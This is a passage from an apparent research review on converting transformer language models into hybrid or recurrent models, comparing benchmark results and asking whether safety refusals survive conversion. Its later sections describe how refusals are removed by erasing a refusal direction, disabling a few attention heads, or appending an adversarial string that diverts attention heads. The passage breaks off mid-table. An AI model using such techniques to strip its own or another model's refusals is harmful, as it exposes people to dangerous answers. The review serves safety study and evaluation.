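| Hybrid Mamba2 | 7 | 43.7 | 28.3 | 63.3 | 53.6 |
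| Pure KDA | 0 | 34.7 | 22.8 | 47.9 | 49.5 |
| Pure Mamba2 | 0 | 28.2 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |

Keeping a quarter of the attention layers raised IFEval scores by 12 points for KDA and by more than 15 for Mamba2. The choice between KDA and Mamba2 mattered less, with gaps of 3 points between the hybrids and 6.5 between the pure recurrent models. Likelihood scoring again made the students look closer to the teacher. On ARC-Easy, the pure KDA student trailed the teacher by 6 points under likelihood scoring and by 23 when it had to write the answer.

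The hybrid KDA student kept 82% of the teacher's IFEval score, but this probably overstates how much instruction-following ability it kept. The pure Mamba2 student scored 28.2 on IFEval even though it scored below chance on ARC-Easy when it had to write the answers. If a broken model scores roughly 28, the hybrid KDA student kept only about 64% of the teacher's score above that level. It also had 500 million tokens of instruction training to relearn the skill, so the 64% does not come from the copied weights alone.

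### Which training choices helped?

Kostelec and colleagues also varied the instruction training of the hybrid KDA student. In one comparison, they trained it either to reproduce the sample answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning, or to match the teacher's probabilities at every position in those answers. They computed the loss over either the whole text or only the answer. These are the scores after 500 million tokens.

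| What the student learns to match | Loss covers | IFEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag, written | HellaSwag, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | Prompt and answer | 26.4 | 26.5 | 23.2 | 47.7 |
| Sample answers | Answer only | 29.8 | 32.9 | 23.7 | 46.1 |
| Teacher's probabilities | Prompt and answer | 46.9 | 17.6 | 33.6 | 45.2 |
| Teacher's probabilities | Answer only | 47.5 | 39.8 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

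Matching the teacher's probabilities raised IFEval scores by 18 to 20 points. A sample answer contains only one next word at each position, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been acceptable. Ordinary fine-tuning did better only on GSM8K with the loss on the whole text.

Restricting the loss to the answer more than doubled the GSM8K score of the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities. It made little difference to the IFEval score at this length of training, but raised it from 42.3 to 49.0 in runs of 750 million tokens.

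In the HellaSwag columns, likelihood scoring ranks the four versions in the reverse order of their written scores, so it can mislead engineers who use it to choose a recipe. The version with the lowest written score even beats the teacher's likelihood score of 47.3.

The choice of instruction data also had a large effect. Across the six collections that Kostelec and colleagues compared, the average on six written benchmarks ranged from 26.2 to 46.9. The best collection was AM-Qwen3-Distilled, which includes answers written by Qwen3 models and checked for correctness, so it closely resembles what the teacher would write. OpenHermes 2.5, a popular general collection, reached 35.2. ServiceNow's *The Apriel model family* also reports that distilling the company's reasoning model on pretraining data "failed dramatically", while using worked reasoning from the teacher's own fine-tuning data succeeded.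 The six benchmarks did not include IFEval, so the benefit for instruction-following is likely but not shown.

Freezing the remaining attention layers during instruction training raised scores by an average of 5.2 points when the model had to write its answer, but by only 0.4 when answers were scored by likelihood. Kostelec and colleagues think these layers otherwise lose abilities they learned in pretraining. Freezing the MLP layers, however, lowered IFEval from 47.5 to 39.9. As in Goldstein and colleagues' experiments, these copied layers had to change for the student to do well.

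Some of these choices conflict with other recipes. Kostelec and colleagues found that adding even a small amount of ordinary next-word prediction to the loss harmed the student's knowledge. A weight of 0.01 lowered its score on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, from 35.7 to 27.3. Hauzenberger and colleagues found the opposite and relied mostly on next-word prediction. The two groups used different data, recurrent layers and model sizes, any of which might explain the disagreement.

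The measured loss also depends on how the model picks its words. In the main tests, the models drew each word at random according to their probabilities, with some adjustments. When they always took the most probable word instead, the best-trained student in the table above fell from 47.5 to 42.9 on IFEval and the teacher rose from 57.1 to 58.2, so the gap grew from about 10 points to about 15.

All of these comparisons use a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, which scores only 57.1 on IFEval. A larger student has more capacity to learn the teacher's behavior and adapt to the new layers, so the best recipe may differ at 7 or 70 billion parameters. Kostelec and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only the gap between the two kinds of grading likely to hold at every size. The QRWKV6 result supports that view for one larger model.

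### Why small errors grow in a written answer

A model that writes has many chances to go wrong. If it takes a wrong turn at each token with probability $\epsilon$, the share of answers with at least one wrong turn in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error, about 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one. A single error can be enough to fail, as when an answer must contain no commas and the model writes one. Reasoning models write much more than 500 tokens. One of Raje and colleagues' student models wrote a sample solution to a contest problem that is about 10,000 tokens long, and at the same error rate practically every text of that length would contain an error.

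The formula assumes that errors are independent, and it treats them all alike. But many errors do no harm, and a good model often corrects its own. Students trained by off-policy distillation have had little chance to learn to correct errors, because each prediction they make in training follows fixed text from a web page, a dataset or the teacher. When a student makes an error in its own answer, it has to continue from text unlike its training text, which makes another error more likely. Likelihood scoring cannot detect this problem because the student writes nothing.

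Raje and colleagues found that students trained this way can fall into repetition or unrelated prose. They suggest that the recurrent state worsens the problem, because a wrong token alters the state from which the layer makes every later prediction. A transformer also keeps its wrong tokens, but as separate entries in the KV cache. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not separate the effect of the recurrent state from that of training on fixed text. They could test this by applying the same distillation to an ordinary transformer damaged to a similar degree.

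### Training the student on its own answers

On-policy distillation addresses the problem directly. The student answers a prompt, and the frozen teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. If the student makes a mistake, it learns from the teacher's probabilities how to continue from there.

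Raje and colleagues built this into a method called OPAL and applied it to two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL-0530. They first aligned the new layers on 100 million tokens and distilled the whole student on about 900 million tokens of fixed text, starting with short passages and moving to passages of 32,000 tokens. The student then wrote 2 billion tokens of its own. Its answers were limited to 512 tokens at first, and the limit doubled, up to about 32,000, whenever the student stopped getting closer to the teacher. Later in training, harder mathematics problems replaced the easier ones. The teacher was always the original model because the aim was to recover lost abilities, not add new ones.

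Unlike Kostelec and colleagues, they trained the remaining attention layers, using a tenth of the other layers' learning rate during distillation on fixed text. They don't report a test with those layers frozen, so it is unclear whether freezing would have helped their students too.

For the on-policy stage they used reverse KL, which swaps the two models in the loss:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_T(y)}$$

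The original loss, forward KL, is high when the student assigns low probability to a token to which the teacher assigns high probability. Reverse KL is high when the student assigns high probability to a token to which the teacher assigns low probability. Suppose the teacher gives two good next words probabilities of 50% and 49.9%, and a bad word 0.1%.

| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
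|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1.9%, 0.1% | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Forward KL favors the student in the second row, which covers both good words but would write the bad one a fifth of the time. Reverse KL favors the student in the first row, which nearly always writes the same good word. The student in the first row is clearly better for long answers. Reverse KL does not by itself make distillation on-policy. *Apriel-H1* also found that it worked better than forward KL, but used it on fixed reasoning text.

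The results on mathematics were far better than those of earlier conversions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Its student | MiMo-7B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |

The students kept 83% and 93% of their teachers' average scores across these four benchmarks and two variants of GSM8K. They also matched their teachers at finding facts in long documents. But their losses were large on AIME, a difficult contest whose solutions tend to be long. The AIME figures are somewhat uncertain because another table in the paper gives the Qwen student's AIME 2025 score as 35.0 instead of 40.4.

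Raje and colleagues also tested whether it matters who writes the training text. They trained the Qwen student from before the on-policy stage on the same mixture of prompts, but with fixed answers from either the datasets or the teacher. After 400 million tokens, the student trained on its own answers scored 33.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 17.1 for dataset answers and 17.5 for the teacher's. On MATH-500 the scores were, in the same order, 87.0, 78.1 and 80.0. The student's own answers therefore worked better than the teacher's, but part of the advantage may come from a different loss, because the two students with fixed answers appear to have trained with forward KL.

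On likelihood-scored tests, the OPAL students score lower than some earlier ones. OPAL's Qwen3-4B student averaged 59.6 on six commonsense and knowledge benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues' student of the same model averaged 64.8. But on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the OPAL student scored 83.2 and Chen and colleagues' student scored only 14.9. Someone who chose between the two by likelihood scores alone would pick the one that solves far fewer word problems.

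### Does this restore instruction-following?

Raje and colleagues tested commonsense, knowledge, retrieval and mathematics, but not instruction-following. During training, the student wrote answers to prompts from Dolly-15K, a collection of ordinary instructions, so this training may well have helped it follow instructions. But most of the named prompt collections are mathematical, and none consists of harmful requests that would let the teacher demonstrate refusals.

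A brief search turned up no study that tests a converted model on IFEval before and after on-policy distillation. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "on-policy" in another sense. Its method tests hybrid designs on the internal signals those designs produce, and uses the results to decide which layers should keep attention. The chosen student then trains on fixed web pages, and the main benchmarks concern long documents and recall.

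Reinforcement learning is another way to train a student on its own answers. *M1* (2025) used it after distillation to improve the mathematics of its student, a hybrid reasoning model. The training omitted the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point, because that penalty made training unstable. The loss therefore rewarded better mathematics but had no term to preserve how the student had learned to respond to other requests.

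The best instruction-following results come from hybrids that went through extensive ordinary fine-tuning. Half the attention is evidently enough for these models to follow instructions nearly as well as a transformer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' half-attention hybrids averaged 74.9 on instruction-following tests, compared with 77.8 for an equally trained Qwen3-8B transformer. On IFBench, a newer test of exact instructions, their best 8-billion-parameter reasoning hybrid scored 39.0 and the equally trained transformer 39.7. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 48.2 and the transformer 49.0.

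The original Qwen3-8B scored only 31.6 on IFBench, so the new training taught both models to follow instructions better than the original. That training used up to 150 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter models, about 50 times as many as OPAL used. These results therefore do not show that conversion preserved the original model's instruction-following.

The choice of which attention layers to keep affected mathematics more than instruction-following. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept attention at regular intervals instead of in the layers most important for long documents, the average mathematics score fell from 65.1 to 53.5, while the instruction-following score barely changed, from 74.9 to 75.2. A student's mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to how well it follows instructions, and OPAL's success in mathematics cannot replace the missing IFEval result.

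## Has anyone measured the safety of a converted model?

No one appears to have published safety measurements for a converted model. A short search of arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear, found no results for any converted model on refusal, toxicity, over-refusal (declining harmless requests) or jailbreaks (prompts written to get harmful answers from a model that would otherwise refuse). Developers may have tested their models privately, or posted results on model pages and forums, which the search did not cover.

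The missing test would simply give the student model and its teacher the same harmful requests and compare their attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Comparing their responses to harmless requests that sound alarming would measure over-refusal. Wang and colleagues have released their student models, as have Chen and colleagues, so an outsider could run these tests without training anything.

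### What the conversion studies tested instead

Most groups convert models to process long texts more efficiently, and they choose their benchmarks accordingly. Two recent papers are typical. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct into a hybrid that uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers and sparse attention, which reads only selected blocks of the earlier text, in the rest. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed two kinds of attention inside each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, keeping full attention in a quarter of the attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer.

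The table lists what the main benchmarks of five conversion studies cover.

| Study | Chat evaluation | Written instruction-following | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 | None | None (TruthfulQA comes nearest) |
| Chen and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | MT-Bench | IFEval | None |
| Pan and colleagues | None | IFEval | None |
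| Tan and colleagues | None | None | None |

These groups also don't consider safety when they decide which attention to keep. To find the important heads, Tan and colleagues run the original model on pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. They swap a single head's output from one run into the other and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. Their formula can average the results over several abilities, but they used only five retrieval tasks, with eight pairs of inputs for each. Pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones might identify the heads that matter for refusing, which an engineer could then keep too.

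### What the developers say about alignment

The most direct statement is still Chen and colleagues' warning that training on web pages during conversion may weaken both instruction-following and alignment. They consider it an open question how to recover the original model's abilities efficiently. Yet a few lines later, their impact statement says, in stock wording, that the work has no societal consequences that need highlighting. If the warning is right, one consequence that does need highlighting is that people will download converted models that refuse less than the originals.

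There is now some evidence for the half of the warning about instruction-following. Pan and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, distilled it on 3 billion tokens of general text and then trained it on 11 billion tokens of mostly long documents. They report that the converted model followed instructions substantially worse unless they fine-tuned it again. Even after 500,000 fine-tuning examples, it scored 68.8 on IFEval, while the original scored 81.0. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to the amount and quality of their fine-tuning data.

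Refusals may not have fallen by a similar amount. Post-training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, but the student may lose one skill and keep the other. It could use commas when told not to and still refuse to help with a poisoning, or it could format its answers correctly and no longer decline anything.

Pan and colleagues included safety tasks in their second round of fine-tuning, which used another 500,000 examples and also covered mathematics, code, science and dialogue. They tested the resulting model only on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so these results don't show whether the safety examples worked. If they did, the converted model's refusals probably follow those examples more than the original model's behavior. The team found that imitating the original model helped during training on general text but gave no consistent benefit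 during fine-tuning.

One version of the student then went through on-policy distillation on mathematics problems with a different teacher, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Its score on the AIME 2024 contest rose from 33 to 47. This stage did not reward the student for refusing, and any tendency to refuse that it regained in the previous stage could have weakened again without affecting the published scores.

### Why similar predictions are not enough

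A converted model still needs a separate safety test even if it predicts text almost exactly as its teacher does. The student in *Attention to Mamba*, for example, reached a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for its teacher, Pythia-1B. But perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text, and very few of them begin a refusal, so a change in how often a model refuses might barely affect it.

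Suppose that one token in every 100,000 of the test text opens a refusal, and that the student gives this token a probability of 10% where the teacher gives it 90%. In practice the student would then comply with most of the requests that the teacher refuses. The first figure below is what this adds to the average loss per token, and the second is the whole difference in loss between the two Pythia-based models:

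$$\frac{\ln(0.9/0.1)}{100{,}000} \approx 0.00002 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{14.01}{13.86} \approx 0.011$$

In this invented example, losing nearly all refusals accounts for about one five-hundredth of a difference that most engineers would already consider small. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that two models can agree on tokens or internal features and still differ in ways that matter for safety.

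### TruthfulQA, the nearest substitute

The closest thing to a safety result for converted models is the TruthfulQA scores from Wang and colleagues. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The scores below are for converted models that kept half of their attention layers, before and after DPO.

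| Original model | Original's score | Student's recurrent layer | Student before DPO | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.67 | Mamba | 40.02 | 46.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.67 | Mamba2 | 40.31 | 50.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.01 | Mamba | 42.02 | 48.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.01 | Mamba2 | 34.78 | 50.28 |

Before DPO, three of the four students scored a little below the original model and one scored above it. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the drop from 42.67 to 40.02 may be due to chance. After DPO, all four students scored 3 to 12 points above the original.

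TruthfulQA results don't show that conversion does little harm to safety or that DPO more than repairs it. The benchmark's questions are harmless, and the right response is nearly always to answer them, so it barely tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can know that knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis and still explain to anyone who asks how to build a weapon, and an accurate explanation would be truthful.

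Another problem is that Wang and colleagues used likelihood scoring, so the students never wrote a response that could have been a refusal. In one of their experiments, the Zephyr student built without the teacher's attention projections got almost the lowest possible score on MT-Bench but scored 34.01 on TruthfulQA. That is less than a point below the Mamba2 student of Llama-3.2-3B before DPO, which scored 6.5 on MT-Bench. The two scores come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but a test that barely separates a working assistant from a broken one is weak evidence about refusals.

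Data contamination may also explain part of the gains from DPO. UltraFeedback, which supplied many of the training prompts, originally included questions from TruthfulQA. Unless those questions were removed from the versions used here, the student models were trained on some of the test questions.

Removing attention does seem to have done real damage in one set of models. The Mamba2 students of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all trained with DPO, scored 57.74 with half the attention, 55.33 with a quarter, 50.00 with an eighth and 40.20 with none. Their general knowledge, measured by MMLU, also fell from 55.70 to 45.19 over that range, so they may simply have known fewer of the answers.

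### Did the teachers refuse in the first place?

Converting Pythia-1B is a reasonable way to study architecture, but it can't show what happens to safety training. Pythia-1B's developers only pretrained it and never taught it to act as an assistant, so it had almost no refusals for the converted model to lose.

Zephyr, the teacher in several of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, is only slightly more useful for this purpose. Its developers had left safety for later. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an independent test of several open models on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had the lowest toxicity score. Zephyr was among the models with higher scores, as was Mistral-7B-v0.1, the pretrained model its developers started from, so chat training had evidently not made Zephyr cautious.

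This limits what anyone could learn by testing Zephyr's students. If Zephyr refused 10% of harmful requests and its student refused 5%, the student would have lost half of its teacher's refusals, but a test with 100 prompts could easily miss the difference. A drop from 90% to 45%, also a loss of half, would be obvious in the same test.

The Llama students are better subjects because Meta trained the original chat models to refuse harmful requests. The students of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 learned from a much larger Llama, so a fair comparison would include that teacher as well as the original small model. It would also test the students before and after DPO, which could have changed their refusals as it changed their TruthfulQA scores.

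### Hybrids trained from scratch

Safety results exist for hybrid models trained from scratch. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers and attention in the rest. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested it as one of 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues used about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets, including prompts disguised by 56 jailbreak techniques. They also wrote passages that imitate a model's reasoning as it starts to plan a harmful task, and added these either to the end of the user's prompt or to the beginning of the model's response. They ran a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, nine times on each response and used the majority result to decide whether it was safe. To rank the models overall, they took each model's highest attack success rate on each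 dataset and averaged the five figures.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were the three safest models. Alibaba made both Qwen3-Next and the classifier, which might favor responses in the style of Alibaba's own models. But that cannot be the main explanation for Qwen3-Next's result, because the GPT-OSS family ranked safest and Alibaba's older models did worse.

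A hybrid can therefore be at least as safe as most transformers of its generation, though the architecture probably contributes little to that safety. Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, an attention-only model that Alibaba released two months before Qwen3-Next, was also much safer than the company's earlier models. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability, training data and training methods matter more for safety than size or architecture.

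Models without attention can also refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) studied refusal in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2. None of these is a converted transformer. Recurrent layers do not make refusal impossible, so if a converted model stops refusing, the likely cause is something about the conversion or its training data.

But none of this shows whether refusal survives conversion. Qwen3-Next had recurrent layers from the start, so it learned to refuse with them in place. In a converted model, recurrent layers replace attention after the original model has already learned to refuse. The 13 families that Li and colleagues tested do not include a converted model, and comparing models across families would mix the effect of architecture with differences in data, size and training.

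Their results are still useful for choosing a teacher for the missing test. Many published conversions start from Qwen2.5 or the original Qwen3 models, which were less safe than Alibaba's releases from July 2025 onward. Pan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which belongs to the July 2025 generation. If the safety improvement extends to a model that small, the teacher would refuse many harmful requests, and comparing it with the student at each training stage could show when the student stopped refusing them and whether the safety examples restored the refusals.

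## Where does refusal sit in the network, and does conversion touch it?

Safety training seems to make its most important changes in the MLP layers, which conversion copies, so a converted model has a fair chance of keeping its teacher's refusals. But an MLP layer can respond to a harmful request only if the attention layers pass it information about that request, and conversion replaces those layers.

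### The argument from copied weights

One reason to expect most refusals to survive conversion is that it copies the teacher's MLP layers, which hold most of what makes a model refuse. This reasoning applies even if the conversion text contains no harmful requests.

The first premise, that conversion leaves the MLP layers unchanged, is true only at the start. Several recipes later retrain these layers, and two groups got worse student models when they froze them, so an engineer can't simply freeze them to preserve refusals.

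The second premise is harder to check. The most direct evidence comes from moving weights between models.

### Moving weights from a safer model into a less safe one

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used two pairs of models with the same architecture within each pair, where one model had an extra round of safety training. In the first pair, the safer model is RealSafe-R1-7B, made by training a Qwen-based DeepSeek reasoning model on about 15,000 safety examples. The second pair is Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on safety data. They copied either the MLP weights or the attention weights from the safer model into the other one and counted how many refusals this added.

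They used only prompts that the safer model refused and the other model answered. A mixed model would therefore refuse almost none of them if it had gained none of the safer model's refusal behavior, and nearly all of them if it had gained all of it.

| Pair | Test | Refusals with MLP weights copied | Refusals with attention weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen | AdvBench | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
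| DeepSeek-Qwen | TwinPrompt | 19 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | SGXSTest | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | Larger check | 61 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 21 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The samples are small, so with 17 refusals out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. But chance can't explain gaps as large as 17 to 0 or 61 to 8, and copying the MLP weights produced more refusals than copying the attention weights in every comparison. It also led to over-refusal. In the larger check, the model with copied MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the one with copied attention weights refused 2.

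Part of the gap comes from the MLP layers' larger size. In the Qwen-based models, they contain about seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so four MLP layers have about as many weights as all the attention layers together. Copying the MLP layers four at a time restored between 4 and 13 of the 100 refusals, and copying all the attention layers restored 8, so attention did about as well per weight. For conversion, the total effect matters more than the effect per weight, and the MLP layers account for most of the total.

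Even so, the MLP weights were often not enough. In the larger check, the two mixed models refused 61 and 8 of the 100 prompts, so neither refused at least 31 of them. On SGXSTest, the same calculation for the Llama pair gives at least 26 of 30 prompts that neither model refused. Apart from some random variation in the answers, refusing those prompts must depend on MLP and attention changes together, or on weights that the researchers copied in neither case.

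Zong and colleagues also searched for the most useful group of four MLP layers. Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches, but that ranking overstates their importance. In the Qwen-based pair, they restored 10 refusals on AdvBench, compared with 9 for the next best group, and they tied with four other groups on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, no single group restored more than two refusals on any test. Layers 8 to 11 also ranked first in the larger check, with 13 refusals against 11 for the runner-up.

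The effects of the groups were not additive. In the Llama pair, copying the eight groups separately restored a total of one refusal on AdvBench, while copying them together restored 17. In the Qwen-based pair, copying six of the seven groups restored 24 refusals on TwinPrompt, and adding the seventh reduced this to 19. Each layer evidently depends on the output of the layers before it, which is a concern for conversion because it inserts new layers between the copied ones.

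A bigger problem with applying these results to conversion is that every mixed model had a full set of working attention layers, whether they came from the safer model or the other one. A converted model has lost some or all of its attention. The experiment therefore shows where the two models differ, but not everything that a refusal needs.

### Attention heads that refusals depend on

Studies that disable attention heads find that refusals can depend heavily on a few of them. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that interfering with one head of Llama-2-7b-chat raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%. That head has about 0.006% of the model's parameters. For Vicuna-7b, a less cautious model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. Disabling such heads barely affected scores on ordinary question-answering tests, so a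 conversion that damaged these heads could look successful on the usual benchmarks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found a similar concentration in four chat models, using 50 harmful prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused a request about poisoning but answered it in detail when 50 of its 1,024 attention heads were disabled. Switching heads off at random during training spread the safety behavior over more heads and made the models harder to jailbreak. A teacher trained this way might lose fewer refusals in conversion, though their experiments did not include conversion.

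These studies offer little help in choosing which attention layers to keep, because their results differ on where the important heads are. Zhou and colleagues found the most important head of Llama-2-7b-chat in one of the first few layers. In the same model, Huang and colleagues found the important heads mostly in the middle and upper layers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which examines reasoning models, places the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers. The studies measure importance in different ways, which seems to affect where they find the important heads.

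Where refusal sits also depends on how the model learned to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three pretrained models to refuse. They then ran each model on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, swapped the output of one component between the two runs, and measured the effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, an attention head had the largest effect, −0.33 on a scale where positive values promote refusal. Because the head reduced refusal, losing it in a conversion might make the model refuse more, so this result may not contradict the argument from copied weights.

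In the same model, MLP layers played the larger role after other training methods. When the training examples included written reasoning about whether a request was harmful, the largest effect came from an MLP layer, at +0.90. After preference optimization, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Qwen3-8B, MLP layers mattered most with all three methods, which is encouraging because many conversions start from Qwen models. In Gemma-2-9B, two of the methods produced roughly equal effects in attention heads and MLP layers.

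Nguyen and colleagues trained these models themselves on a fairly small set of examples, rather than using the released chat models that engineers usually convert. Some of the models were bad at judging what to refuse. The Llama model with supervised fine-tuning still gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts in one test, and it refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Refusal may sit in different places in a model with more thorough safety training. Still, the study shows that refusal can sit in different places in two teachers with the same architecture, so one successful conversion would not guarantee that the next will succeed.

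### Old attention weights are enough, but attention has to work

The transplant study and the attention-head studies can be reconciled. Zhou and colleagues also replaced a safety-trained model's attention weights with those from before its chat and safety training, and the model stayed almost as safe. Both this result and Zong and colleagues' indicate that safety training makes few essential changes to attention. Yet damaging a single head in the safety-trained model removed many of its refusals. Refusals seem to depend on a function that attention learns mostly in pretraining and that safety training hardly changes.

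Attention probably contributes to refusal by carrying information about the request to the position where the model starts its answer. MLP layers can't do this because they process each token position separately. After conversion, the recurrent layers and any remaining attention layers must carry that information.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can measure whether this information arrives. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's internal vectors over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, and took the difference:

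$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is called the refusal direction. The researchers found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from a model's internal vectors stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

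Describing refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different categories of prompts that a model should decline. If a model uses several directions, a conversion could preserve its refusals in one category and lose them in another, and an average refusal rate would hide the loss.

Post-training creates most of this signal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the refusal direction of the chat model OLMo-3-7B had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in its pretrained version (identical directions score 1, unrelated ones about 0). If conversion damages the signal, training on ordinary web text is unlikely to restore it, because pretraining on such text did not create it.

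The experiments by Arditi and colleagues also show that the usual benchmarks are a poor measure of refusal. The researchers compared the largest model in each of five families with a version that could no longer represent the refusal direction. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 1.4 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in every case, but only by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.1 students also had small TruthfulQA losses before DPO, so they could have lost almost none of their refusals or almost all of them.

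### What the new layers have to deliver

An attack on a small transformer, Qwen 1.8B Chat, best illustrates the danger. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the user's instruction. When the researchers added a string of text designed to suppress refusals, the heads attended to that string instead, and the refusal signal fell to about the level for a harmless request. The model's weights, including those in the MLPs, were unchanged, and the refusals disappeared because the heads passed on the wrong information. This was one small model and one string, but a badly trained recurrent layer could accidentally have the same effect.

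Zhou and colleagues offer a second hint. They disabled heads in two ways. One method nearly silenced a head's output. The other made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that its output at position $t$ became a plain average of the values:

$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i$$

Silencing attention heads chosen over a whole set of harmful prompts raised the attack success rate by about 2 points or less on average. Making heads spread their attention equally across tokens raised it by more than 60 points. The comparison is not exact because the two methods picked out largely different heads, but a blurred output may be worse for refusals than no output. This is relevant to conversion because blurring is the typical weakness of recurrent layers. However, equal attention is an extreme case, and the damaged heads were not retrained, whereas conversion trains the new layers to reduce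 such errors.

Refusals of short requests may survive conversion, because a recurrent layer may only need to pass on a rough signal that the request is harmful. That should be easier than retrieving an exact number from a long document. Goldstein and colleagues' student model could still hold a conversation, so its new layers must have passed on much of what users asked.

Reblitz-Richardson studied four chat models and located the refusal decision at the marker that separates the user's request from the model's reply. Chat software inserts such markers automatically, but web pages hardly ever contain them, so converting a model on web pages gives the new layers little training at that position. A new layer could therefore copy attention accurately on web text and still make errors at the marker.

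The alignment loss may make such errors hard to notice. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction was among those along which the model's internal vectors vary least. The alignment stage minimizes squared distance, which depends mostly on the directions that vary a lot. If a direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance in a layer's output, a student could lose it entirely and add only 0.1% of the layer's total variance to its squared error. The conversion studies did not measure errors along the refusal direction, so this damage is worth checking for but has not been shown.

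### Refusal in models without attention

Bosco and Srinivasan found that the recurrent models they studied represent harmful requests in much the same way as transformers do.

Researchers first trained a simple harm detector on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran Llama and Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model with no attention, on the same prompts and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of vectors. A rotation can turn a set of vectors but can't stretch or reshape it, which limits how well it can match two models that work differently.

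On Falcon-Mamba, the rotated detector perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts with closely matched wording, scoring 1.00. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the hardest category of prompts, which the researchers had held out, the rotated detector scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own detector scored 0.78. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts lowered the score to 0.33, so the match depends on the two models representing the same prompts in similar ways.

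A detector shows only that the information is present. To test whether the models use it to refuse, Bosco and Srinivasan removed Llama's refusal direction from each recurrent or hybrid model and compared the effect with that of removing a random direction.

| Model and place of removal | Attack success before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
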